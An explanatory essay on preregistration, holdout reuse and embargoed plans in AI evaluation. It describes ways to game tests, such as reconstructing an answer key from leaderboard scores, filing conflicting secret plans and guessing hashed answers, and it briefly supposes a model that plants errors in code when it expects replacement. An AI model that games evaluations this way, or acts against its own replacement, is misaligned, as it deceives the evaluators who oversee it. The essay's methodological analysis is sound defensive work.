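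A reader who knew about all 100 submissions could apply the Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold to 62%, so 59% would not pass. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that this kind of correction is easy when the submissions are known and don't depend on the test set. It fails when people choose each new submission based on earlier scores, as almost everyone who tunes a model does.

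The coin-flipping team can exploit this with one more submission. It takes its 100 sets of answers and reverses every answer in each set that scored below 50%. This turns a 47% into a 53%, so all the sets now score at or slightly above 50%. The team then answers each item by majority vote among the sets. The combined submission will score about 71% on the leaderboard, far above the corrected bar, but still 50% on new items. The team has used the 100 scores to partly reconstruct the answer key without seeing any item or correct answer.

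An honest team wouldn't do this on purpose, but it does much the same thing, more slowly, if it keeps the changes that raised its score and drops the ones that lowered it.

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets people consult a secret test set many times without learning it. The analyst has a training set to use freely, and the algorithm guards the held-out set (the "holdout" of the paper's title). A query is any function that gives each example a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm compares the function's average on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, it replies only that they are close. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted, meaning that the result reflects accidents of the training set. Only then does the algorithm return the held-out average,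 blurred with a carefully chosen amount of random noise. (The paper's introduction says "training set" at this point, but the analyst can already compute that average, so this is almost certainly a slip.)

Suppose the coin-flipping team submits to Thresholdout instead, with a large public practice set and a threshold of 12 points. Its submissions score about 50% on the practice items and nearly always within 12 points of that on the secret ones, so Thresholdout almost always returns "close". The team can't tell which sets to reverse, so the majority vote is useless.

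The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single example can affect the answers an algorithm gives. If the answers hardly depend on any one example, the analyst can learn little from them about this particular set of examples. For a held-out set of n independent examples, Thresholdout can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n².

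The algorithm has drawbacks. Analysts can't verify differences smaller than the threshold, which would frustrate developers who compete over half a point, and any numbers they do get are noisy. The guarantee holds only until they have overfit a limited number of times. The formula describes how the limits grow, so the owner of a 200-item test can't use it alone to work out how many queries are safe. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies the n² limit as a weakness and proposes a related mechanism that covers a wider class of hypotheses. This mechanism would let scientists explore one part of their data freely and consult the held-out part only to confirm a finding before publication.

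Some limit of this kind may be unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² such queries from an adversary who knows the population the data came from and adapts each query to the earlier replies. Thresholdout can answer more only because most of its replies reveal so little about the data.

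Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, uses a simpler idea that suits AI evaluations well. It answers only yes-or-no questions about the held-out set, such as whether a model's accuracy reaches a certain value. If a given analysis would mislead on fresh data with probability β, and all the earlier replies can be recorded in k bits, the chance that the next analysis misleads is at most 2ᵏ × β. When the replies are nearly always the same, k is very small.

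For the 200-item test, the custodian could announce only whether each submission reaches 65%, and close the test once one passes. Guessing by coin flip would reach 65% less than once in 50,000 tries. As long as every reply is "no", the team has nothing to adapt to, so the chance that any of 100 such guesses passes is below 0.2%. The arrangement works because the team learns almost nothing about how to improve, which developers would dislike.

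### The template of 2023

Few AI researchers routinely used either algorithm when registering studies. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) made a more modest proposal, that researchers record how often they had looked at the data. It provides a template for studies that train a model to predict something, such as who will repost a message.

Such studies don't fit an ordinary registration, because researchers usually choose the type of model by trying several. The template therefore has two phases. Before any training, researchers state the question, the outcome, the variables they will use, and how they will build the training and test sets. They also state the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare against. At this point they may have looked at each variable separately, but they must not have looked at how the variables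 relate to the outcome. After training, and before touching the test set, they record the finished model and its settings, list any changes to their earlier answers, and answer the question "Have you in any way previously accessed the test data?"

Hofman and colleagues give an example of why the measure of success belongs in the first phase. With the same data and variables, a model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because hardly any posts get that many, while a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result as a success and leave out the second, without misusing the test set.

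They then watched six PhD students use the template to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers, in sessions of 90 minutes each. Beforehand, the researchers gave the students a training file with the outcome columns shuffled, as in the university arrangement above, and they withheld the test data until the last phase. Several students needed reminders to commit to one approach. One decided during training that a different way of filling in missing values would have been better, but kept to the registered one.

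Minutes after the students completed the form, the researchers asked what they would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan or look for the cause without reporting a new score. The other three described steps the form was meant to prevent, such as adjusting the model and testing it again, which would bias the result unless they reported every attempt.

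The study covered only six students at one university, who described what they might do rather than what they had done, so it can't show how common this is. It is better evidence that people don't learn from a form alone why the test set should be used once. It also shows the value of a custodian. All six could truthfully answer "no" to the question about earlier access because they couldn't have had any, though some remarked that the question might be hard to answer in their own work. Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the template, wrote in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that registration is still "an honor system", and that treating it as a stamp of good science would be dangerous.

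### A plan frozen among finished runs

By 2026, some researchers had begun to say in their papers which results existed before the plan. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) studied whether the ranking of two AI systems can change when only the scoring changes. Most of their tests involve programs that list the relations between the people, places and things mentioned in a document. In one case, they kept both programs' outputs fixed and switched from the original answer key to a corrected one, which turned one program's lead of 0.031 into a deficit of 0.005.

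They froze their plan at 14:59 on 3 October 2026 and recorded its digital fingerprint. Their log of changes begins two minutes later and now holds 147 timestamped amendments. They label the reversal just described as exploratory, along with a result that depends on a margin of 0.10 chosen after the freeze.

The labels on the three main comparisons are the most informative, because all three include runs or outputs that existed before the freeze. One uses the outputs of older models that the researchers didn't rerun. Another combines three existing training runs with two described in the plan as "bridged". The last includes three runs from 17, 18 and 19 September and ten added after the freeze, which makes 13, although the registered wording has 15. Lu and colleagues write that the freeze fixes "the analysis protocol, not the data", and call these comparisons "confirmatory in discipline rather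 than prospectively registered".

This unusual candor lets readers find the weak spots. The comparison with the September runs passed its significance test, but the tested quantity came only from those three runs, all from before the freeze. Two gave +0.031 and one gave −0.017. The plan had also named a different statistic for the same comparison, which was negative for 13 of 15 random seeds (the numbers that set the chance elements of a run). Lu and colleagues downgraded the result to preliminary. The other two comparisons remain significant without it.

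Labeling runs as before or after the freeze doesn't show what the researchers knew about the earlier ones. The plan describes the comparison based on older models as a "historical D-score (existing, not rerun)". If the models' outputs existed on 3 October but nobody had calculated the score, the comparison could be Level 1 or higher on the scale that PCI Registered Reports uses. If somebody had, it is Level 0, however carefully the team followed the plan afterwards. One more sentence in the registration, saying who had computed what by 14:59, would have settled the question.

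## Registering before the tested model is released

Nobody outside the developer can run an experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet, and Thomas and colleagues use this fact to set a registration deadline. They designed their protocol for researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to sort thousands of documents. It has four steps:

1. The researchers develop their prompts and settings on current models, as freely as they like.
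2. They register one complete procedure, along with a rule for deciding which future models are eligible.
3. They wait until a company releases an eligible model.
4. They run the registered procedure on the first such model and report the result.

Registering before the tested model is released restores the deadline that easy reruns had undermined. A team can still try many versions of its test before it registers, but only on models that won't supply the evidence. Readers can check the order by comparing the registration date with the model's release date, and the team can't alter either.

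The registration must cover everything the team could otherwise adjust after the release. Thomas and colleagues adapt the short form used by AsPredicted, where the answer to "Data collected yet?" is "no" because the confirmatory model isn't out. Researchers specify the prompts, the randomness settings, whether the model sees items singly or in batches, what counts as a valid answer, and how they will handle invalid answers, such as refusals. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) notes that researchers seldom report how they handle refusals, and describes one study that kept resampling the model until it produced a number.

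Researchers using Vaccaro's template give the exact model version, but an unreleased model may not have a name yet, so they register a rule for which models qualify. Thomas and colleagues want the rule to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release is eligible. They suggest naming the eligible model families, setting limits on price, benchmark scores or invalid answers, and planning for new families. If the rule is loose, a team could test the first release, dislike the result, and argue that the model was never eligible. Thomas and colleagues' own rule is a little loose because it covers "mid-tier" models, and readers could easily disagree about which models those are.

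### Two effects that don't exist

The protocol protects readers only if a setting that produces a false result on one model usually doesn't produce one on the next. To measure how often this happens, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks with no true effect, so any effect a model found was false.

In the first task, a researcher wants to show that AI wrote many of the peer reviews at a scientific conference. The models labeled 100 reviews from 2020 as human or AI. Chatbots weren't widely available then, so the true share of AI reviews should be zero. In the second task, a researcher wants to show that a diet program works. The models read 100 pairs of food diaries, each from one person on two consecutive days, and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody in the data had received any program, and the second day had fewer calories in 49 of the 100 pairs.

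They ran both tasks under 11 settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some settings changed only the randomness or gave the model ten items at once. Others pushed the model towards the desired answer, for example by describing the diet program as promising. They counted a result as a hack if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diet pairs.

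Their main measure is the mitigation rate, the share of hacks that the next model doesn't repeat. H(m, c) is 1 if setting c produces a hack on model m, and 0 otherwise. The mitigation rate is the number of cases where H(m, c) = 1 and H(next model, c) = 0, divided by the number of cases where H(m, c) = 1 and a next model exists.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat labeled 8% of the reviews as AI when the prompt hinted that polished or generic wording might be a sign of AI, so H = 1. The rules skip the next release, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it gave no usable answers. The release after that, Grok 4.1 Fast, labeled 2%, so H = 0 and the case counts as blocked. When another prompt asked the models to consider evidence that AI had written the review, the rate rose from 3% on GPT-5.1 Chat to 6% on Grok 4.1 Fast. That hack also worked on Grok 4.1 Fast, so it adds to the denominator but not to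 the numerator.

The next model failed to repeat the hack in 17 of 23 cases in the review task (73.9%, 95% interval 53.5% to 87.5%) and in 32 of 44 cases in the diet task (72.7%, 95% interval 58.2% to 83.7%). These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the cases as independent when many involve the same pair of models.

Most of those comparisons used models that were already out. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the procedure on 25 March 2026 and testing the six eligible models released afterwards. Seven settings had produced hacks on GPT-5.4, the last model released before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first released after it. That is encouraging, but the sample is very small and covers only one pair of models. GPT-5.4 also wasn't on the registered list of pilot models, because it had only just come out. Using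 it didn't inflate the result, since the protocol blocks all five hacks if we start from GPT-5.3 Chat instead.

### How much of this was luck?

The 53% threshold in the diet task is very low. Someone flipping a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose it to make small shifts visible, and they say an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. By that standard, the 11 settings produced almost no successful hacking of the diet task. Only two of the 184 usable diet results reach 59%, while 184 independent sets of coin flips would produce about eight.

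This makes the 72.7% hard to interpret. One can calculate from the published table that, in the diet task, the next model crossed the threshold in 27% of cases where the previous model had and in 24% of cases where it hadn't. A setting that worked for one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work for the next, and most of the diet hacks were probably luck. The protocol does stop lucky results from carrying over, but fresh items could do the same without a new model.

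The review task is better evidence. When a setting had produced a hack on one model, the next model crossed the threshold in 26% of cases, compared with 10% otherwise. The settings therefore had some lasting effect, but most of the hacks failed on the new model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 13% of the reviews as AI when it received them ten at a time and none when it received them singly. Testing that setting on a hundred new reviews would probably have given another false result, because the error came from how this model handled batches. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the next release, labeled none as AI under the same setting.

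### Choosing a setting that will survive

Thomas and colleagues simulated two strategies that a cunning researcher might use instead of picking a hack at random. One is to register the setting with the highest rate on the latest model. The other is to register the setting that has produced the most hacks so far, even if it fails on the latest model. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks under both strategies.

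The second strategy has some promise, though, because a few settings worked repeatedly. In the diet task, the prompt that included worked examples crossed the threshold on 8 of the 17 models with usable answers, including models from all four companies. This fits evidence cited in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) that different language models often make highly correlated errors.

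Models from the same company may share even more. In the review task, a prompt that praised AI detection and gave rules for unclear cases produced hacks on five OpenAI models in a row, from GPT-5 Chat to GPT-5.4, and on no other company's model. A researcher who had accepted only OpenAI's models could have found that hack on the first of these and reused it on the next four. Thomas and colleagues found that the protocol blocks at least half of hacks within any single company, but they warn that the numbers are small.

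Across both tasks, hacks carried over in 7 of 11 cases where the next model came from the same company, and in 11 of 56 where it came from a different one. The same-company cases come from only two pairs of models, so the exact size of the difference is unreliable. The difference is still a good reason to accept models from several companies, as the protocol recommends. The researcher then has to guess which company will release next, and anyone can see from the registration if the list of accepted companies is suspiciously short.

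A team could also overissue, registering several hacks and publishing only the one that survives. If each hack has about a 26% chance of surviving and the chances are independent, a team with three secret registrations has about a 60% chance that at least one survives. Thomas and colleagues reply that registries discourage this by blocking near duplicates or eventually making embargoed plans public.

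They have a stronger argument against waiting for a newer model instead of registering. Four of the six models released after their registration still allowed at least one hack. A team that waits without registering can search the new model for such a hack, and it needs to find only one.

### Whether real effects survive

A protocol that rejected every finding would have a perfect mitigation rate, so Thomas and colleagues also checked whether theirs misses real effects. They resampled the diet pairs to create data in which the second day truly was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, in steps of 5 percentage points. They drew 500 datasets at each level and recorded how often the next model detected an effect that the previous one had found. They compared this rate with the rate from retesting the same model on resampled pairs. The confidence intervals overlapped at every level, and the researchers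 conclude that switching models causes no detectable loss of statistical power.

Overlapping intervals could hide a modest loss. The task also suits the protocol, because a meal's calories don't depend on which model estimates them, and any competent model should find a large difference. The result is therefore reassuring for researchers who use a model to measure something other than the model itself, which is what the protocol is for.

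It is much less reassuring for the invented team, whose question is about one particular model. Suppose the team finds the effect on the current model, registers, and then finds nothing on the next release. Under this protocol, the team can't tell whether the first result was false or whether the first model plants errors and the second doesn't.

The team could use it to ask whether the next eligible release plants errors, a sensible question for evaluators who test every new model anyway. But if the question is about a model people already use, the team needs new items. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), an audit of three named commercial models, first ran an exploration set and used the patterns it found to formulate ten directional comparisons for each model. A team that works this way can register its comparisons and test them on items it has held back. It should run the tests quickly,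 before the company changes the model; the audit sent all its requests within two days.

Researchers who use a model only to label data can also pay people to label some of it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that researchers could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the null hypotheses it tested by choosing among ordinary models and prompts. It also found that 100 human labels controlled false positives better than 100,000 labels from language models. Statistical methods can combine the two kinds of label, but Thomas and colleagues object that these methods leave researchers free to keep searching among models and prompts, and tend to miss real effects. A team that can afford human labels could also register for the next model.

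### Early access

The argument depends on the researchers having had no access to the model when they registered, and a release date doesn't prove this. The developer's staff and outside testers can use a model for months before the public can, with the testers' terms varying by contract. Ordinary users sometimes use an unreleased model without knowing it. For example, xAI served Grok 4.1 to users for two weeks in November 2025 before announcing it. Anyone with early access can search the model for a hack, register it, and wait for the launch, and the published dates will still show that registration came before release.

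Thomas and colleagues' own study shows how uncertain a release date can be. They write that none of the later models existed when they registered on 25 March, and they date Grok 4.20 to 31 March. Their registered rule required eligible models to be listed on OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, and OpenRouter's *Grok 4.20* page also gives 31 March. But xAI's *Release Notes* (2026) list Grok 4.20 as live on 10 March, fifteen days before the registration, and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* page gives 14 April.

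Nothing suggests that the researchers used Grok 4.20 before registering, but xAI's customers could have if xAI's date is right. It is also unclear whether everyone was using the same model, because OpenRouter lists benchmark scores for a build labeled "0309" and for a "v2" of it. The main finding is the same either way. By xAI's date, Grok 4.20 was the last model before the registration and Claude Opus 4.7 was the first after it. Four of the five hacks that Grok 4.20 produced disappeared on Opus 4.7.

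A better rule would exclude any model that customers could use anywhere on the day of registration, and would name the platform whose listing will be used to determine which release came first. The team should also declare that none of its members has used the model in any form, including a beta version or an unnamed preview. The protocol still depends on the team declaring this honestly, but only people with early access could cheat, rather than anyone with an internet connection.

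### The wait

The wait for an eligible model is usually short. A researcher who registered on a random day between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next one, with a median of 10.3. The longest gap, over the winter, was 49 days. The wait is longer under narrower rules. A researcher who accepted only OpenAI's models and registered on a random day between August and late April would have waited about 38 days on average.

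The developer can read a plan that is public during the wait. This hardly matters when the study is about calories. But if the invented team publishes the prompts it will use to look for planted errors, a developer could train the behavior away on those prompts before the launch and leave it intact everywhere else. Such a team needs an embargo at least until it has run the test.

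## How an embargoed registration works

The Open Science Framework (OSF) lets researchers embargo a registration, keeping it private for up to four years. Suppose the team in our example finishes its form on 12 October 2026. The form contains the eleven prompt settings, the final coding tasks and the rule for refusals, and the developer shouldn't see any of it before the test is over.

### From submission to release

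At the last step, the team chooses whether to publish the registration on OSF immediately or embargo it. According to *Submit Your Draft Registration*, a team that wants an embargo picks the date the registration will become public, in this case no later than 12 October 2030. OSF won't issue a DOI, the permanent identifier that papers use in citations, until the registration is public.

OSF then emails every contributor who has administrator rights. If they all approve, the registration takes effect at once. If one of them objects, it becomes a draft again. If nobody answers within 48 hours, it takes effect anyway. OSF counts this time from midnight to midnight, so automatic approval can take a little longer than two days. A team could run a short AI evaluation many times while its plan is still pending. The invented team should therefore have every administrator approve by email before it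 starts the final run. It should also avoid changing its files in the meantime, since any change makes the archiving fail and the team has to submit again.

OSF now holds a frozen copy. The authors can add an update, which highlights what they changed, but they can't alter the original form or its attached files. They can edit descriptive details such as keywords, but to correct the title or the list of contributors they have to withdraw the registration and file a new one. The new registration carries a later date, so a team that forgets to list a co-author can lose the earlier date it needs.

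During the embargo, outsiders can't see any of the registration's fields, including the title, authors and date. Anyone who tries the link gets a "Page Not Found" error, according to *Leveraging View-Only Links for Private Projects and Embargoed Preregistrations on OSF* (2024). This is stricter than the old policy, announced in *Important Update to Registrations on OSF* (2015), which left the title, description, contributors, creation date and embargo length visible. Embargoes under that policy lasted at most a year.

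The team can still show the plan to chosen people. An administrator can create a view-only link for a journal's reviewers and hide the contributors' names. Hiding the names doesn't change the attached files, so reviewers can still identify the author of a prompt file if its header includes a name. A preprint that appears during the embargo also needs a view-only link, or its readers will get the error page. Some research communities run their own registries on OSF. *Moderation Dashboard* lists embargoed registrations among those that a community's moderators approve, so a team that uses one of these registries should assume the moderators can read its test questions.

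The team can end the embargo at any time but can't restore it afterwards. *End an Embargo Early (Registrations)* describes the same approval rule as for submission, in which all administrators must agree and silence for 48 hours counts as agreement. This is a poor rule for secret test questions, because if one administrator confirms an early release by mistake on a Friday evening and the others don't read their email over the weekend, the questions could be public by Monday. A team with sensitive material should give administrator rights to very few people, and each of them should treat an email from OSF as urgent.

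Withdrawal works much the same way and is also permanent. According to *Withdraw a Registration*, OSF removes the form and files but keeps a page with the title, contributors, description, DOI, any reason the authors gave, and the dates of creation, registration and withdrawal. A team that published its plan by accident can withdraw it and file an embargoed copy. In *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*, OSF asks such teams to explain the withdrawal and link to the new registration. Withdrawing the plan hides its questions from new visitors, but anyone who already downloaded a copy will still have it.

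OSF's withdrawal instructions assume that the registration is already public. They don't cover whether authors can withdraw a registration that is still under embargo, or whether a public page would remain if they did. OSF should clarify this, because a team that could withdraw an embargoed plan without leaving a public record would never have to account for it.

A four-year embargo also depends on the registry lasting four years. The Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing* announces that registration will continue unchanged, but OSF will stop creating projects, the workspaces where teams keep their files, on 16 November 2026. Existing projects will become read-only after 19 February 2027. The Center is making these changes because it can't raise the $4–5 million a year that the full service would need. It expects to remove private projects eventually, with a year's notice, so the invented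 team should keep its working files somewhere else.

### Two other ways to hide a plan

Researchers register a plan on AsPredicted by answering nine questions, and the site turns the answers into a short, time-stamped document with its own web address. The plan's authors must approve it, and it then "remains private until an author makes it public; or remains private forever". They can give reviewers an anonymous copy. Since an update described in the Wharton Credibility Lab's *Platforms Redesign* (2025), authors can also put revealing details, such as names or places, in square brackets. Readers see only a marker there until the authors lift the anonymity. Once a plan is public, nobody can modify it, according to ZBW's *Three in One for Open Science* (2025).

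The American Economic Association (AEA) runs a registry for randomized trials in the social sciences, and it hides only parts of an entry. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *FAQs*, researchers can hide selected fields until the trial is complete, so that survey participants aren't influenced by reading about it. AI evaluators have a similar worry that a model could train on the plan or look it up. Researchers can also upload confidential documents, which the registry never shares without their permission. The analysis plan can stay hidden until the trial is complete too, according to *Trial registration*, a guide from J-PAL, a network of economists who run such trials.

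Outsiders can still see that the trial exists and follow its history. For example, one entry's public change log shows that the field "Public analysis plan" changed from "No" in the version of 29 January 2025 to "Yes" in the version of 28 August. Hidden fields apparently don't become public automatically. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *AEA RCT Registry*, the system emails the investigators on the trial's end date to remind them to publish those fields, and they can postpone that date. Most AI evaluations wouldn't qualify for this registry, though an experiment that randomly gives some workers an AI assistant might.

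| Service | What is hidden before release | Who can lift the embargo | Is release automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSF | Everything, including the title and authors | All administrators, whose silence for 48 hours counts as consent | Yes, on the chosen date, at most four years after submission |
| AsPredicted | Everything | An author | No, a plan can stay private forever |
| AEA registry | Selected fields, the analysis plan and confidential documents | The investigators | Apparently not; they get a reminder on the trial's end date |

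### Filing every answer

When plans are secret, a team can easily cheat by filing several that conflict and revealing only the one that came true. This is a stronger form of overissuing, because conflicting predictions can cover every possible result. If a study has five yes-or-no outcomes, 32 plans cover all the combinations. Someone guessing at random would get all five right about 3% of the time, but a team that files all 32 plans is certain to have one that is correct. The extra plans take little work, because the team can copy the first and change a few words in each.

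Conflicting analyses do more damage than conflicting predictions because they change the number that the paper reports. For example, the invented team's three possible rules for refusals gave error rates of 8%, 10% and 28% on the same answers. A team that files an embargoed plan for each rule can wait until after the run to choose which rate to report. A developer who wants to reassure readers can release the plan that gives 8%, and a critic who wants to alarm them can release the one that gives 28%, each with a genuine registration dated before the run.

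AsPredicted gives readers almost no protection against this. The rival plans can stay private forever, and ZBW's *AsPredicted* notes that the service has no searchable directory, so outsiders can't count them. OSF eventually makes the rival plans public. But if the invented team finishes its run in a week and releases the winning plan with a preprint, the losing plans can stay hidden until October 2030. By then the developer will probably have retired the model, and few people will remember the paper.

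The trick is harder in the AEA registry. Staff review each entry before posting it and, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Registration Guidelines*, delete duplicates. Eleven public entries for the same trial would also look odd. A team could still try to store several confidential documents under one entry and later authorize the release of only one.

### What it costs to stop this

Automatic release burdens an honest team the least, provided the team knows in advance how long it needs secrecy. Often it doesn't know. An evaluator may want to keep a test set in use for six years, and a company may still not have fixed a flaw when the embargo ends. Shorter embargoes would expose cheats sooner but hurt these studies more. Automatic release also helps only if somebody looks for a team's other plans and can find them, and a cheat can hide them by registering each one under a different colleague's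 name.

A registry could also publish the number of embargoed plans each author holds, which outsiders can't currently get from OSF or AsPredicted. The number would help readers as soon as a paper appeared, without revealing any plan's content. A reader who saw that the team had ten other plans under embargo could assume that all eleven tested the same hypothesis and divide the 5% significance threshold by eleven. That would be unfair to a laboratory whose ten other studies were unrelated, but the laboratory could respond by describing them in general terms.

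The count of embargoed plans can itself reveal sensitive information. If an evaluator who works mainly with one developer goes from no embargoed plans to three in a week, competitors may guess that a new model is coming. Updating the count only once or twice a year would hide most of this, but readers would have to wait longer for it. Authors could also avoid being counted by ignoring the email that asks them to approve a plan. AsPredicted used to delete a plan if an author failed to approve it within six days, but since October 2025 it has removed that author and kept the plan.

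Visible titles, which OSF required in 2015, let readers see whether the hidden plans concern the same question, but they also reveal the most about those plans. A developer who saw a title like "Planted errors in code when a model expects replacement" would know what to train away. The title of a security study or a confidential test could reveal just as much. Researchers would respond with titles like "Study 4", which keep the secret but give readers little more information than the number of hidden plans.

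For most AI evaluations, combining automatic release with a count seems best. Readers get a warning from the count when they first see the paper, and after the release they can check whether the warning was justified. Visible titles are worth requiring only when the topic is already public and the exact questions are secret.

Without waiting for registries to adopt this, a team can state in its paper how many other registrations it has filed on the same question, under whose names, and when each will open. On OSF, a false statement could be exposed when the embargoes end. A journal could also ask for the list in confidence, which would keep the number from competitors. Under anonymous review, the editor has to check the list, because reviewers who don't know who wrote the paper can't search for the team's other registrations.

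### Reading a plan after its release

When the plan becomes public, a reader should first check the date of registration, not the date the authors created the record or the date the embargo ended. Registration has to come before the first run on the final items or, for existing data, before the authors had any access to the outcomes. A registry entry alone doesn't show that it did. J-PAL explains that the AEA's journals require researchers to register field experiments but let them do so at any time before they submit the paper. The AEA registry marks trials registered before the intervention began with an orange clock icon.

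The reader then needs the right version of the registration. An AEA entry has one master DOI, which always leads to the current version, and a separate DOI for each earlier version. A reader who follows the master DOI may therefore see a plan that the authors revised after they had the results. The registry logs every edit to its own fields. But if the authors replaced an uploaded analysis plan, the log shows only that the document changed, so the reader has to download and compare both copies. J-PAL relays economists' advice to edit a registration at only one or two milestones, because frequent amendments make it hard to work out what the researchers originally registered.

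OSF freezes the files attached to a registration, but not prompts stored elsewhere that the plan only links to. Readers have to check that those prompts haven't changed since registration, and a hash of the prompt file in the registration would let them do so.

The next part is the access statement, in which the researchers declare what they had already seen. The reader should compare it with the paper's account of its pilots. If the researchers declared that nobody had run the model, but the paper mentions "early experiments" with the same tasks, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

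Comparing the plan with the results is worthwhile only after that. It helps to list the registered comparisons before opening the paper, so that the reader doesn't look only for the results it emphasizes. For the invented team, the list would have eleven rows, one for each setting, with the measure, the statistical test and the rule for refusals. The reader fills in each result and where it appears, and marks any that are missing or come from a different test. Analyses in the paper that don't match any row are exploratory.

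The reader then checks whether the authors disclosed each deviation from the registration, when they made the change and what they knew by then. Switching to a different refusal rule before the run because the scoring program couldn't recognize refusals probably does no harm. But if they switched after seeing the error rates, the reader should ask for the result under the registered rule.

### How often papers leave things out

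In *Beyond Publication Bias* (2026), the economists Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale. They extracted 5,048 hypotheses from 317 trials entered in the AEA registry between 2015 and 2017, then searched for the results. Eight to nine years after registration, results were available for only 42% of the hypotheses in the average study.

Part of the gap comes from studies that never led to a paper. But even among the 256 that did, the average study reported results for only 52% of its hypotheses. When the researchers counted only results that matched the registered hypothesis without modification, the share of hypotheses with results across all 317 studies fell to 29%. It fell to about 20% when they also required the result to be in the main text and not hard to find.

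Of the available results, 64% were null, so the evidence that researchers hid null results is weaker than expected. By contrast, null effects were missing more often in the older sample that Nosek and colleagues cited. Ensinck and Lakens estimated in 2023 that close to half of the preregistrations on OSF remain unpublished, and that a lack of clear positive results was one common reason. Economists may be more willing to publish null results than psychologists are, or the missing results in economics may differ from the available ones.

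Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues tested this by asking for the missing results. They randomly assigned studies to groups and emailed the researchers who ran 266 of them. A general request with a blank form had no measurable effect on the number of available results. Other groups received a form that listed each hypothesis beside the closest result the team had found. Across those groups, the share of hypotheses with available results rose by about 6 percentage points, and the researchers explained why results were missing for another 9 points. An offer of paid help made no further difference.

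The recovered results were null about as often as the published ones, which is some evidence against selective hiding. It isn't conclusive, because the recovered results came from only 27 studies, and authors with something to hide had reason not to reply. More than half of these results had already been available in places the researchers had missed, so this type of search also overstates how much authors leave out.

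The reasons researchers gave for missing hypotheses also limit what we can infer about AI from these figures. For about half of the missing hypotheses they explained, the trial had failed, never taken place, or produced no data on the question, as happens when a partner organization pulls out or a survey loses its funding. An AI evaluator whose plan lists eleven prompts can nearly always run all eleven, so a missing result should worry readers more.

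Longer plans had a larger share of their results missing. In studies with more than ten hypotheses, results were available for 32% of the hypotheses on average. A long plan is also slow to check. One study of preregistrations, which the blog Data Colada criticized, had a preregistration of 6,247 words.

Even the number of hypotheses in a plan is partly a matter of interpretation. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues had two people code each study and then reconcile their versions. Study authors who checked the coders' wording of their hypotheses agreed with 82% of the 620 they judged, but thought the coders had misread the others, which numbered more than 100. Registering an empty results table would prevent most of these disputes. The invented team's table would have one row for each prompt setting and columns for the error rate, the number of refusals and the test result. The team would have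 to explain any cell still blank in the paper.

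## Proving a date with a hash commitment

A team that embargoes a registration still has to give the registry its whole plan, and moderators at some registries can read it. The team can instead keep the plan private and publish a hash commitment, a short fingerprint that anyone can check against the plan once the team reveals it.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string or to find two files that share one. The invented team would commit to its plan in four steps:

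1. It generates 32 random bytes, called the salt, and puts them in front of the plan.
2. It computes c = H(salt ‖ document), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the document follows directly after the salt.
3. It publishes c and keeps the salt and the plan secret.
4. After the test, it publishes both. A reader hashes them in the same way and checks that the result is c.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which examines ways to certify AI models that their owners keep private, lists two properties that a commitment needs. It must be hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about the document, so the developer cannot learn the team's prompts early. It must also be binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same c to two different documents, so the team cannot swap the prompts after seeing the results.

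Binding can fail if the team doesn't state the salt's length when publishing c, because the hash depends only on the combined string and not on where the salt ends. If the plan began with "Count refusals as failures", the team could later claim that this sentence was the end of the salt and reveal a plan without it, and the hash would still match. A reader might notice that a supposedly random salt ended in English, but stating the length in advance is a simpler safeguard.

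### Guessing a document from its hash

Suppose the developer knows everything in the team's plan except the pass mark, a whole number from 1 to 100. If the team publishes an unsalted hash, the developer can hash the plan with each of the 100 possible marks and see which result matches. A laptop can do this in well under a second. This works because the plan has so few possible versions, not because the hash function is flawed.

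A short salt barely helps. Four random digits raise the number of guesses to a million, which a laptop can try in about a second. With 32 random bytes, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible salts for each pass mark, too many for any computer to try. The team also needs a new salt for every document, because revealing a document also reveals its salt, and anyone could then try to guess the contents of another document that used the same salt.

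Short test answers are just as easy to guess. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, describes a planned mode that stores the expected answers as commitments. Developers can't read the answers, but the testing software can check submissions against them. A salt won't protect these answers if developers can run the software, because they could submit guesses until one passed. A yes-or-no answer would take at most two tries. The evaluator has to keep control of the software or limit attempts.

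### Every byte counts

To check the hash, a reader needs exactly the file that the team hashed, because one extra space produces a completely different hash. The check will fail if a mail program alters the line endings or a word processor saves a new "last modified" date inside the file.

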